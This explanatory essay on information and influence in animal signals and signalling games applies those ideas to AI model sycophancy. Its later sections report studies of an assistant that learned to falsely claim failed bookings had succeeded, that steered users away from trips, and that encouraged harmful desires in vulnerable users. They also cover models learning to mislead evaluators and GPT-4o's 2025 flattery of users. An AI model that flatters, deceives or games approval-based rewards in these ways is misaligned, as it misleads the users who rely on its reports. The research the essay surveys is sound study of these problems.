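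Other researchers tried a version of this experiment with meerkats' alarm calls and found no such transfer, even though meerkats can recognise each other's voices. In a later experiment, Allen and two colleagues played two contact calls from opposite sides of a meerkat, about four seconds apart. The listener became more watchful when both calls came from the same individual, which could not have moved that fast, than when they came from different individuals. Meerkats may not use this ability to discount an alarm, perhaps because ignoring a true one is too dangerous. A failure to find transfer is therefore poor evidence that a call carries no information.

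### A preference for a sound that predicts nothing

The best case for influence without information comes from the túngara frog and its relatives. Michael Ryan, who studied them for decades, also co-wrote the 2009 and 2010 critiques of information.

A male túngara frog calls with a whine, to which he can add up to six short "chucks". The whine alone attracts females, but they chose a whine with one chuck over a plain whine in 86 per cent of 3,662 tests. This might be because chucks tell a female something useful about the male. To test whether females could have the preference without that benefit, Ryan and Stanley Rand turned to a related species, *Physalaemus coloradorum*, whose males do not produce chucks. They added a chuck to the end of recordings of that species' own call, and its females preferred the altered version (described in Tarano and Ryan 2002).

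A chuck cannot help a *coloradorum* female choose between the males around her, since none of them makes one. Ryan's explanation is sensory exploitation, in which males evolve a signal that takes advantage of a bias the females' senses already have. On this view, chucks spread among túngara frogs because females already liked them. Ryan, Fox and Wilczynski (1990), in *Sexual selection for sensory exploitation in the frog Physalaemus pustulosus*, looked for such a bias in the tuning of the frogs' inner ears. One proposal is that a whine stimulates only one of the ear's two hearing organs, while a whine with chucks stimulates both. Even Seyfarth and colleagues, who defend the concept of information, accept that signallers' influence may help to explain cases like this.

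Ron (2008) points out that the explanation requires the preference to have evolved before the chuck. Ryan and Rand inferred this order from the living species. Both have the preference but only one has chucks, so the simplest account is that their common ancestor had the preference but not the chucks. But the ancestor may have had chucks that the *coloradorum* line later lost. In that case, the preference could be left over from a time when chucks were informative. Ron used several methods to reassess how the frogs' calls and preferences evolved, and a University of Maryland course summary reports that his work does not support the classic interpretation.

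That weakens the frogs as evidence about why chucks evolved. It matters less for the narrower claim that a feature can influence a receiver without informing her about her present surroundings, because *coloradorum* males have no chucks now, even if they once did. The test also supports a claim only about the chuck. Both versions of the call indicated that a male of the females' own species was nearby, so the chuck added influence to a signal that was already informative.

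Signals can also carry some information, but much less than biologists assumed. Nestlings beg with gaping postures and calls, which biologists often treat as an honest sign of hunger. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, measured how well these displays show how long a spotless starling chick has gone without food. In wild broods, hungrier chicks adopted more intense postures, but posture and calling together reduced uncertainty about food deprivation by less than 5 per cent. Chicks that had eaten recently often looked much like chicks that had not. These figures cover only hunger, so begging might still tell parents about something else.

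### What the designs leave open

None of these experiments shows that receivers benefited from responding, either in the trial or over evolutionary time. In the playbacks they often did not, since a vervet that ran up a tree interrupted what it was doing when there was no leopard to escape. Biologists infer that responding usually benefits receivers, arguing that they would otherwise evolve to ignore the signal. Playing a few calls cannot test this directly. Biologists would need to compare the survival and offspring of animals that respond with those of animals that do not, in a place where real predators hunt them.

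The experiments also show little about why the sender calls. Cheney and Seyfarth argue that monkeys do not call to change what others know, and that listeners learn what a call means from experience. A dominant baboon may grunt to her victim because she is in a friendly mood and wants to handle the victim's infant. If peace usually follows grunts, the victim can still learn from them.

The experiment shows that information matters, but it doesn't rule out other effects of the call. Hens that had already found corn still searched briefly when they heard it. The sound may have some direct effect on hens, or the call may have raised the chance that there was more corn to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a hen that finds three kernels learns that there is food around but not how much.

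## How can information and influence be measured separately?

Measuring information means checking how much messages reveal about the facts beyond what the receiver already knew. Measuring influence means comparing what receivers believe or do with and without the message. Neither shows whether the message helped the receiver. A third measure, receiver benefit, is how much better the receiver's decisions turn out, by its own goals, with the message than without it. A simple model shows how a message can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

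### A game with a sender and a receiver

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in 1969. The sender observes the current state of some variable feature of the world and chooses a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and chooses an act. Each then gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act. Lewis assumed that both players choose rationally. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains, the philosopher Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the model also fits animals that don't reason.

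In the bakery example, the state is whether the plan is sound, the message is the assistant's verdict, and the act is investing or not. The woman's payoff is her profit or loss. The assistant's payoff could be whatever its training rewarded, such as her approval, and it need not increase when hers does.

The sender's strategy gives the probability of each message in each state, and the receiver's strategy gives the probability of each act after each message. Anyone who knows both strategies and how common each state is can calculate how much the messages reveal and how well the receiver does.

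### How much a message reveals

Scarantino describes a common way to put a number on information, the difference measure:

d = P(Y given X) − P(Y)

The mating call that raises the probability of a healthy male from 0.5 to 0.9 has a d of 0.4. Stegmann works through a similar case with red deer, whose stags roar at rivals. Suppose half of all rivals are weak, and strong stags roar frequently 80 per cent of the time but weak ones only 5 per cent. Out of 100 strong and 100 weak rivals, 80 strong and 5 weak will roar frequently. A stag that hears frequent roaring therefore faces a weak rival in 5 cases out of 85, or about 6 per cent, so d for the state "weak" is −0.44.

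The difference measure covers one message and one state. Mutual information, which comes from Shannon's theory, covers all of them at once. It is the receiver's uncertainty about the state before the message, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S given M)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H is the sum of −P(s) × log₂ P(s) over every possible state s. The stag begins with 1 bit of uncertainty about his rival's strength. Frequent roaring leaves him with 0.32 bits. Infrequent roaring leaves him with 0.67 bits, because it makes the rival 83 per cent likely to be weak. The average, weighted by how often he would hear each, is 0.52 bits, so the roars carry about 0.48 bits of information on the rival's strength.

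Mutual information counts any reliable association, even a backwards one. On yes-or-no questions, the answers of an adviser that is wrong 90 per cent of the time carry as much information as those of one that is right 90 per cent of the time, because a listener who knew this could reverse them. Stegmann points out that a stag can learn from a roar only if he knows how roaring correlates with strength. A listener who is wrong about the correlation may do worse by acting on an informative signal than by ignoring it.

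The same formula can also measure the association between messages and acts, I(M; A). The biologist Haven Wiley's terms "broadcast information" and "transmitted information" correspond roughly to I(S; M) and I(M; A). Despite its name, transmitted information is closer to influence, since a message can predict what the receiver will do without predicting anything about the world. But it is only an association. If a user's enthusiasm leads to both an assistant's praise and her investment, the praise will predict the investment even if it had no effect. An experimenter has to change the message and see whether the act changes to show influence.

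### An assistant that repeats the user's guess

Suppose a user must decide which of two equally likely states is true, and his own guess is right 60 per cent of the time. One assistant repeats his guess. Its answers are therefore also right 60 per cent of the time, so they carry 0.029 bits about the state. A stranger who saw only the answers would learn a little from them, but the user learns nothing because he already knows his own guess.

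The right measure for him is conditional mutual information, where G is his guess:

I(S; M given G) = H(S given G) − H(S given G and M)

For the assistant that echoes him, both terms on the right are 0.97 bits, so the difference is zero.

A second assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the user guesses. Out of 100 questions, the results would be:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
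|---|---|---|
| User's guess right | 54 | 6 |
| User's guess wrong | 36 | 4 |

The user and the assistant agree on 58 questions and are right about 54 of them, or 93 per cent. They disagree on 42, and the assistant is right about 36 of those, or 86 per cent. After hearing from this assistant, the user has 0.46 bits of uncertainty left on average, so it has given him about 0.51 bits of information.

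Now suppose he consults the echo but thinks it is the second assistant. It agrees with him, and his confidence rises from 60 to 93 per cent. Agreement from the second assistant would have justified that rise, but with the echo he is still right only 60 per cent of the time. A user who sees only examples that confirm his guess can likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Suppose he can bet on his answer. He wins 1 unit if he is right, loses 2 if he is wrong, and gets nothing if he declines. The bet is worth taking only if he is more than two-thirds sure. On his own guess he would lose 0.2 units on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2), so he declines. After hearing the echo, he accepts because he expects to gain about 0.8 units, but he loses 0.2 on average. If he follows the second assistant, he gains 0.7 units on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2).

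The echo's receiver benefit is therefore −0.2 and the second assistant's is +0.7, although both assistants move him from never betting to always betting. The loss depends on his mistake about the source. If he had known that the first assistant was repeating his guess, he would have declined the bet and lost nothing.

The echo could also help a user who is too cautious. Suppose another user's guesses are right 80 per cent of the time, but he thinks they are right only 60 per cent of the time. On his own, he declines bets that would earn him 0.4 units on average. If the echo makes him overconfident, he accepts them and benefits, even though the message carries no information about the answer.

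### A prosecutor who has to tell the truth

A message can also be informative and influential without benefiting the receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses what to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full result.

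With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so the judge is indifferent between the two verdicts, and the model assumes that she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

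The judge starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each defendant's guilt, and the investigation removes 0.28 bits. It also changes her verdict in 60 cases out of 100, but she is still right 70 per cent of the time. Before the investigation, she acquitted everyone, including 30 guilty defendants. Now she convicts those 30, along with 30 innocent people.

A more cautious judge would fare no better. Suppose she convicts only if she is at least two-thirds sure of guilt, because she thinks a wrongful conviction is twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The prosecutor can design an investigation that incriminates 15 innocent defendants instead of 30. He gets 45 convictions, and by her standards the 15 wrongful ones are as bad as acquitting all 30 guilty defendants would have been. In both cases he gives her just enough information to get the verdict he wants.

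Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same reasoning to sales. A car salesman might tell some customers that a car is wrong for them. That makes his advice more credible to the others, ideally for him just credible enough that they are willing to buy. In the model, the seller captures the whole gain from the information he provides.

The judge gains nothing, but she doesn't lose either, because she knows how the prosecutor produced the evidence and draws the right conclusion from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in practice, their limited rationality may partly explain why. The user who mistook the echo for an independent adviser lost money because he didn't know how the assistant produced its answers.

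The three cases come out as follows:

| Message | Information, given what the receiver knows | Influence | Receiver benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo, mistaken for the second assistant | 0 bits | User always bets instead of never | −0.2 units |
| Assistant that is right 90% of the time | 0.51 bits | User always bets instead of never | +0.7 units |
| Prosecutor's investigation | 0.28 bits | Convictions rise from 0% to 60% | None |

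### Comparisons that estimate each quantity

With a real assistant, researchers have to estimate these probabilities. Two tests of the assistant's output need no users. Both use questions with two possible answers, A and B, and repeat each prompt many times.

- **Fact-change test:** Keep the user's stated view the same and change the facts so that the right answer changes from A to B. The score is how often the model answers A when A is right, minus how often it answers A when B is right.
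- **Opinion-change test:** Keep the facts the same and change the user's stated view from A to B. The score is how often the model answers A when the user favours A, minus how often it answers A when the user favours B.

A perfect assistant scores 1 on the fact-change test and 0 on the opinion-change test. An assistant that only echoes the user's opinion scores 0 and 1. One that is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the user's opinion, scores 0.8 and 0. An assistant that chooses at random between echoing the user and giving the 90 per cent accurate answer, doing each half the time, scores 0.4 and 0.5. An assistant that always answers A scores 0 on both tests. It is not sycophantic, but it is useless, so a good result on the opinion-change test means little without the fact-change test.

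A model can reasonably take the user's opinion into account if that opinion is evidence. Suppose the model's own analysis is right 90 per cent of the time and the user's guess is right 60 per cent of the time. The model should keep its own answer either way, but it should be 93 per cent confident when the user agrees and 86 per cent confident when the user disagrees. Experimenters can rule out this reasonable influence by using questions that the facts in the prompt settle, or by making clear that the opinion is uninformed.

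Information is also hard to measure when the user supplies the facts herself. If the woman gives the assistant her rent and expected sales, someone who could work out every consequence of those figures would learn nothing from its verdict. She may not have worked them out, so she can still learn something from the verdict. To estimate how much it adds, researchers should use the judgement she had reached before reading the reply as the baseline, rather than everything that follows from what she typed.

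Measuring influence and receiver benefit requires people, or at least some kind of receiver. These comparisons estimate each quantity:

| Quantity | Keep the same | Change | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the output | User's stated view | Facts | Model's answer |
| Dependence on the user's view | Facts | User's stated view | Model's answer |
| Influence | Facts and type of user | Whether the user gets the message | User's belief or act |
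| Receiver benefit | Facts and type of user | Whether the user gets the message | How well the user's decision turns out, by the user's own goals |

The last two comparisons can come from the same randomised experiment if researchers know the right answer or can wait for the outcome.

Researchers could also give some users advice that the assistant wrote about someone else's case, with the details edited to fit. The tone and length would be much the same, but the verdict would not depend on the user's facts. If users followed this advice as readily as advice written about their own case, and made worse decisions, they could not tell which advice was informative. If they followed it less, something in the informative advice must have helped them tell the difference.

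### Does common interest make senders informative?

Krebs and Dawkins expected signals to depend on how far the sender's and receiver's interests agree. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) measures this agreement in games where sending a message does not itself lower the sender's payoff. Each game has three equally likely states, three messages and three acts. For each state, the paper counts the pairs of acts that the sender and receiver rank in different orders. Its measure of common interest, C, is 1 if the players agree about every pair in every state and 0 if they always disagree.

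For example, suppose that in one state the sender ranks the acts 2, 1, 3 from best to worst, while the receiver ranks them 3, 2, 1. They agree that act 2 is better than act 1 but disagree about the other two pairs. If they agree about all three pairs in the second state and one pair in the third, they agree about five of the nine pairs, so C is about 0.56.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 games with random payoffs at each level of common interest (C). In each game, they searched for a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone) where the receiver's acts carried information about the state. The receiver had no other access to the state, so any such information must have come through the messages. The share of games with an informative equilibrium rose steadily with common interest.

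An equilibrium may exist without evolution ever reaching it, so Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, simulated populations of senders and receivers in which more successful strategies became more common. They ran 15 million simulations from random starting points. Communication evolved in most simulations with complete common interest and in very few with none. It never evolved in 165 of the 1,500 games with complete common interest. In those 165 games, the same act was best in every state, so the receiver had no use for information.

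Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also found a few games that had informative equilibria despite having no common interest by their measure. In one game they constructed as an example, the acts carried 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits about the state. In the first state, the receiver's best act pays her 6 and the sender nothing, while a compromise act pays them 5 each. She chooses the compromise because the sender sometimes sends the same message in the second state, where the act that pays her 6 in the first would pay her nothing. If the message clearly identified the first state, she would choose the act that leaves the sender with nothing.

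The example is less paradoxical than it sounds, because C reflects only the order of each player's preferences, not that both find the compromise almost as good as their favourite. Some games also have informative equilibria when common interest is zero on a stricter measure that includes this. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez don't claim that this can happen when one player's gain is always exactly the other's loss.

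Common interest is a good predictor of how much information signals carry across many games, but it does not reliably predict this in any one game. In one game with high common interest, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found an equilibrium in which signals carried only 0.03 bits of information. Even if a company's interests mostly agreed with its users', that alone would not show that its assistant informs them.

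Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing the sender's and receiver's preferences closer together can reduce the information the sender provides. Their sender, unlike the ones in these games, commits in advance to how it will gather and report evidence. Closer preferences give the sender a reason to provide more information, because the receiver will respond to it more as the sender would like. But the receiver may also need less evidence before doing what the sender wants, which is a reason to provide less.

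In another of their examples, a lobbyist decides whether to fund a study for a politician who wants the best policy for society. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed, extreme one. The lobbyist does best by funding a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and by revealing nothing if it has less. How extreme the fixed policy is doesn't affect this choice, because the lobbyist bears the resulting loss whatever the study finds.

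### When is a message deceptive?

Skyrms used the sender-receiver model to define deception without mentioning intentions or beliefs, so that the definition would apply even to bacteria. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) sets out his account formally. The information that a message carries about a state is log₂ of the ratio of the state's probability given the message to its probability beforehand. This is positive if the message makes the state more likely and negative if less likely. A message is misinformation if it makes the true state less likely or a false one more likely. Misinformation is deceptive if senders send it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense.

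Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, illustrate the definition with an imagined species, using payoffs from one of Skyrms's games. Females are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and after a female signals, the male chooses where to mate. The payoffs are as follows, with the female's first:

| Female's type | On land | In water | On the beach |
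|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send a different one. A male that receives the shared signal does best to choose the beach, which gives him 8 for certain. Guessing between land and water would give him 5 on average. If the female is amphibious, she has deceived him by Skyrms's definition. Her signal has raised the probability that she is terrestrial from a third to a half, and she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, while he gets 8 instead of 10.

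Fallis and Lewis agree that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but they think Skyrms counts too many signals as misleading. The shared signal correctly rules out an aquatic female, which makes the other false possibility more likely but also raises the probability of the truth from a third to a half. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, and by that measure the male's error falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The signal brought his probabilities closer to the truth, so it would be odd to say that it misled him.

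The echo does worse on the same measure. The average squared error in the probability the user assigns to his guess being right rises from 0.24 to 0.35 as that probability goes from 60 to 93 per cent. The higher probability is closer to the truth when his guess is right, but much further from it when his guess is wrong.

Artiga and Paternotte accept that deception usually benefits the deceiver and harms the target, but they deny that it must. They also give examples of deception that they think involve no signal, such as a fish in Lake Malawi that plays dead and attacks the scavengers that approach. They define a deceptive trait or state as one whose function is to cause a misinformative state. This definition still excludes honest mistakes, which cause error without having that function. But applying it requires knowing the trait's function, which cannot be determined from payoffs alone.

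In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly running a communication channel that has to serve them both. For any game, one can calculate the least information the channel must carry to bring each player's losses down to a given level. Some arrangements that equally respect both players' interests still contain signals that are deceptive under Skyrms's definition.

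The mating game shows why this objection has force. Without signals, the male would do best always to choose the water, which would give him an average payoff of 6.7 and the female 4. Both do better with the shared signal, when he averages 8.7 and she averages 10. His payoff can legitimately be compared with either of two baselines. Skyrms's definition uses what he would get if he knew everything, which shows what the sender withheld, and by that standard he loses. Receiver benefit uses what he would get without the signal, and it is positive here because listening was worthwhile.

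A system's overall benefit to receivers does not excuse every sender who uses it. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, an online essay, accepts much of Martínez's analysis but maintains that we can still distinguish messages designed to reflect the facts from messages designed to control other people's decisions. A reader adds in the discussion below the essay that most senders may use a code in a way that reliably helps listeners, which lets a few others exploit the listeners' trust. The anglerfish similarly exploits fish that eat worms, using a lure that looks like a worm. An assistant that echoes its user can likewise benefit from the trust the user has learned to place in advisers who use the same words after checking the facts.

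### Measurements on language models

Cheng and You (2025) applied these measures to language models in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, using experiments based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. One language model (the sender) tried to move another (the receiver) towards a position on a controversial claim. The senders included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and the receiver was always a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Stronger senders achieved larger "persuasion gains", and even a small sender improved substantially after training that rewarded successful persuasion.

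A persuasion gain is the increase in the sender's payoff, which depended only on the receiver's final position. It therefore measures influence, regardless of whether the receiver's belief became more accurate. Cheng and You also define a measure of information, the conditional mutual information between each message and the state, given the conversation so far. This excludes anything the sender has already revealed, just as the calculation for the echo excluded the user's own guess. The receiver was a model, not a person, but 45 people reviewed transcripts to check whether its changes of position were reasonable.

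Information is hard to measure for controversial claims because it is unclear what the possible states are. In the discussion of *bayesian persuasion*, a forum post by the economist Tadepalli, one commenter predicts that defining the set of possible states will be practically impossible in most cases. The states are much easier to define for questions with known answers, or for the bakery plan if the only issue is whether its income will cover the rent.

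*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) studied messages with no agreed meaning. Pairs of AI agents played four standard games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. In some versions, the agents first sent each other ten numbers. The researchers calculated the entropy of these numbers and found them less random than computer-generated ones, most consistently when the agents were told to communicate. The agents often reused numbers from the game's payoffs.

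Low entropy shows that messages have a pattern, but not that they carry information the receiver needs. If an assistant always says "great plan", its messages have zero entropy. Buscemi and colleagues therefore also tested whether the agents' choices depended on the numbers they received. In games played once, their choices depended on numbers from another agent but not on random numbers presented in the same way. This is good evidence that something in the agents' messages influenced the receivers. But the effect on cooperation varied between models, and showing that receivers responded to a message does not show that responding was in their interest.

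## Are a language model's outputs selected for their effect on people?

Some of them are. Preference training makes answers more likely when raters score them highly, so it selects outputs for their effect on raters. Outputs selected this way come close to meeting biologists' definition of a signal. But developers also reward answers for being correct, and models pick up some habits from human writing before anyone rates them. Whether a given habit counts as a signal depends on which part of training produced or preserved it.

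### From natural selection to training

Several works on AI have borrowed from biology to define deception without saying what a model intends. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts Searcy and Nowicki's definition of a deceptive animal signal to an AI sender and a human receiver. In animals, the sender's benefit is a gain in evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure. Developers choose an AI system's training objective, so they can more easily check whether a receiver's response raised the system's score on that objective. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) cites Krebs and Dawkins for a similar definition. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes its definition from research on animal behaviour because it is unclear whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

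Extending the comparison from deception to signals in general takes three substitutions. The first puts training in place of natural selection. Selection needs variation, and a model supplies it by giving different answers to the same prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training then does to any feature of the answers, such as agreement with a user's mistake. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The frequency of the feature changes by

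Cov(feature, weight) / average weight

The covariance is positive if answers with the feature tend to have larger weights. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and agreeing answers have a weight of 3 and corrections a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.5 and the average weight is 2, so agreement rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent. If the model had agreed 2 per cent of the time, the same weights would have raised agreement to only about 6 per cent.

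The population geneticist George Price published an equation of this form in 1970, with an organism's number of offspring in place of the weight. The two formulas are identical if offspring inherit the feature unchanged, so in this idealised case training is a form of selection in the mathematical sense. Real training only approximates this case, partly because adjusting a model to make one answer more likely also changes its answers to other prompts.

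The second substitution replaces the sender's gain with a rater's approval. The analogy is weaker here because the rater and the user are often different people. A frog's call evolves through its effect on female frogs, and female frogs continue to be its audience. But a paid rater may score an answer to someone else's question and have no stake in the answer. The woman with the bakery plan then gets advice in a style that suited the rater.

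Users, raters and developers share the role that adapting receivers play in animal signalling. Users can learn to discount praise, roughly as animal receivers evolve to ignore a signal. Raters can become stricter. Developers can change the reward or withdraw the model, so they can control the sender directly, which no animal receiver can do.

### What raters reward

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the mistake. They conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button.

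In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for such a preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's datasets, where people had already chosen the better answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then used the features to predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

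Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model (a model that predicts ratings) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When users had stated one of 266 misconceptions, the model scored a convincing answer that agreed with them above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured the agreeing answers, since the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no details. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

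Optimising for these scores had mixed effects. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, two kinds became more common.

More recent work by Shapira and colleagues may explain why. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available preference models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore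 make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more accurate on others.

### Habits that models inherit

If a model had a habit before anyone rated its answers, that habit did not arise because of its effect on raters. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of two such habits in 13 models from five families. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and at least one later version of it.

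In one test, the researchers put a wrong suggestion before a multiple-choice question, such as "I think the answer is B". This already made base models more likely to choose B, and a suggestion from a professor influenced them more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind between base models and their released versions, across all the families and four question sets, and the direction was the same in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a suggestion in the prompt therefore seems to come from the original training text.

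Giving in to an objection has a different origin. When a user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answer. Every version developed from a base model abandoned correct answers more often than that base model did.

Preference training did not always cause the habit. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was strongest after the stage in which the model imitates example responses, and preference training then weakened it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. Imitation does not itself reward responses for their effect on raters, although the examples' writers may have favoured an agreeable style. So the same behaviour could be close to a signal in one family and mostly a by-product in another. These were small models giving one-letter answers, and larger models writing at length may develop the habit differently.

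An inherited habit can also become a signal later, as Krebs and Dawkins argue happened with dogs' lip movements. If raters like a model's deference, preference training could exaggerate it in the same way.

### Can training produce misleading answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded answers using two preference models, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. People then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

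| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

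These figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The full version of their critique does not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. That incentive may well be real, but the table is poor evidence of how strongly it affects models under ordinary preference training.

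Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped to show such an incentive in a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models acting as users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users could not see the error and tended to rate the assistant poorly if it mentioned it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the assistant began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather.

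The booking claims show how *Alignment of Language Agents* distinguishes deception from error. A false report of a booking is an error if the model gains nothing from it in training. The trained model's claim counts as deception under this definition because it earned good ratings by misleading users.

In another setting, simulated users told the assistant about harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded encouragement, the trained model used details in the conversations to identify and encourage those users, while giving the others appropriate advice. Training on users' own ratings gives a model more scope to tailor its answers to the rater than training on paid raters' scores, because the model usually has no information about a paid rater. Scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed. The researchers had instructed the simulated users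 to reward harmful replies, so the study shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how often real people give it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI thought the ratings might have combined with other changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory, to make the model sycophantic, although each change had looked beneficial separately. The company gave no results for a version trained without the ratings, so they are a likely but unproven cause.

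OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers' unease was mainly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they used it. Like the ratings used in training, these measures can favour a model that people enjoy over one that is right. Users' approval therefore counted in the model's favour both in training and in the decision to release it.

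OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

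OpenAI reacted much faster than animals can evolve a defence, partly because the flattery was so obvious. An assistant that slightly overpraised ordinary business plans might have stayed in use much longer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Words have conventional meanings, which most animal calls probably lack. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's words have them too. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, trace the doubts to Paul Grice, who held that speakers mean something when they intend to affect listeners by getting them to recognise that intention. Later philosophers held that the meaning of the words themselves depends on such intentions. On this view, if chatbots have no such intentions, their output only looks like language. For this reason, Emily Bender and colleagues called the meaning readers find in it an illusion.

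Stone and Stojnić reply that even people's words can have a meaning the speaker did not intend. They imagine a doctor who means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then carries out a test at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. They hold that social conventions give words their meaning, and that a chatbot needs no mind or intentions to produce meaningful sentences. They also point out that critics who call a chatbot's claims false are assuming that its sentences have meaning. Their view seems right for judging advice, since the woman with the bakery plan has to act on what the words ordinarily mean.

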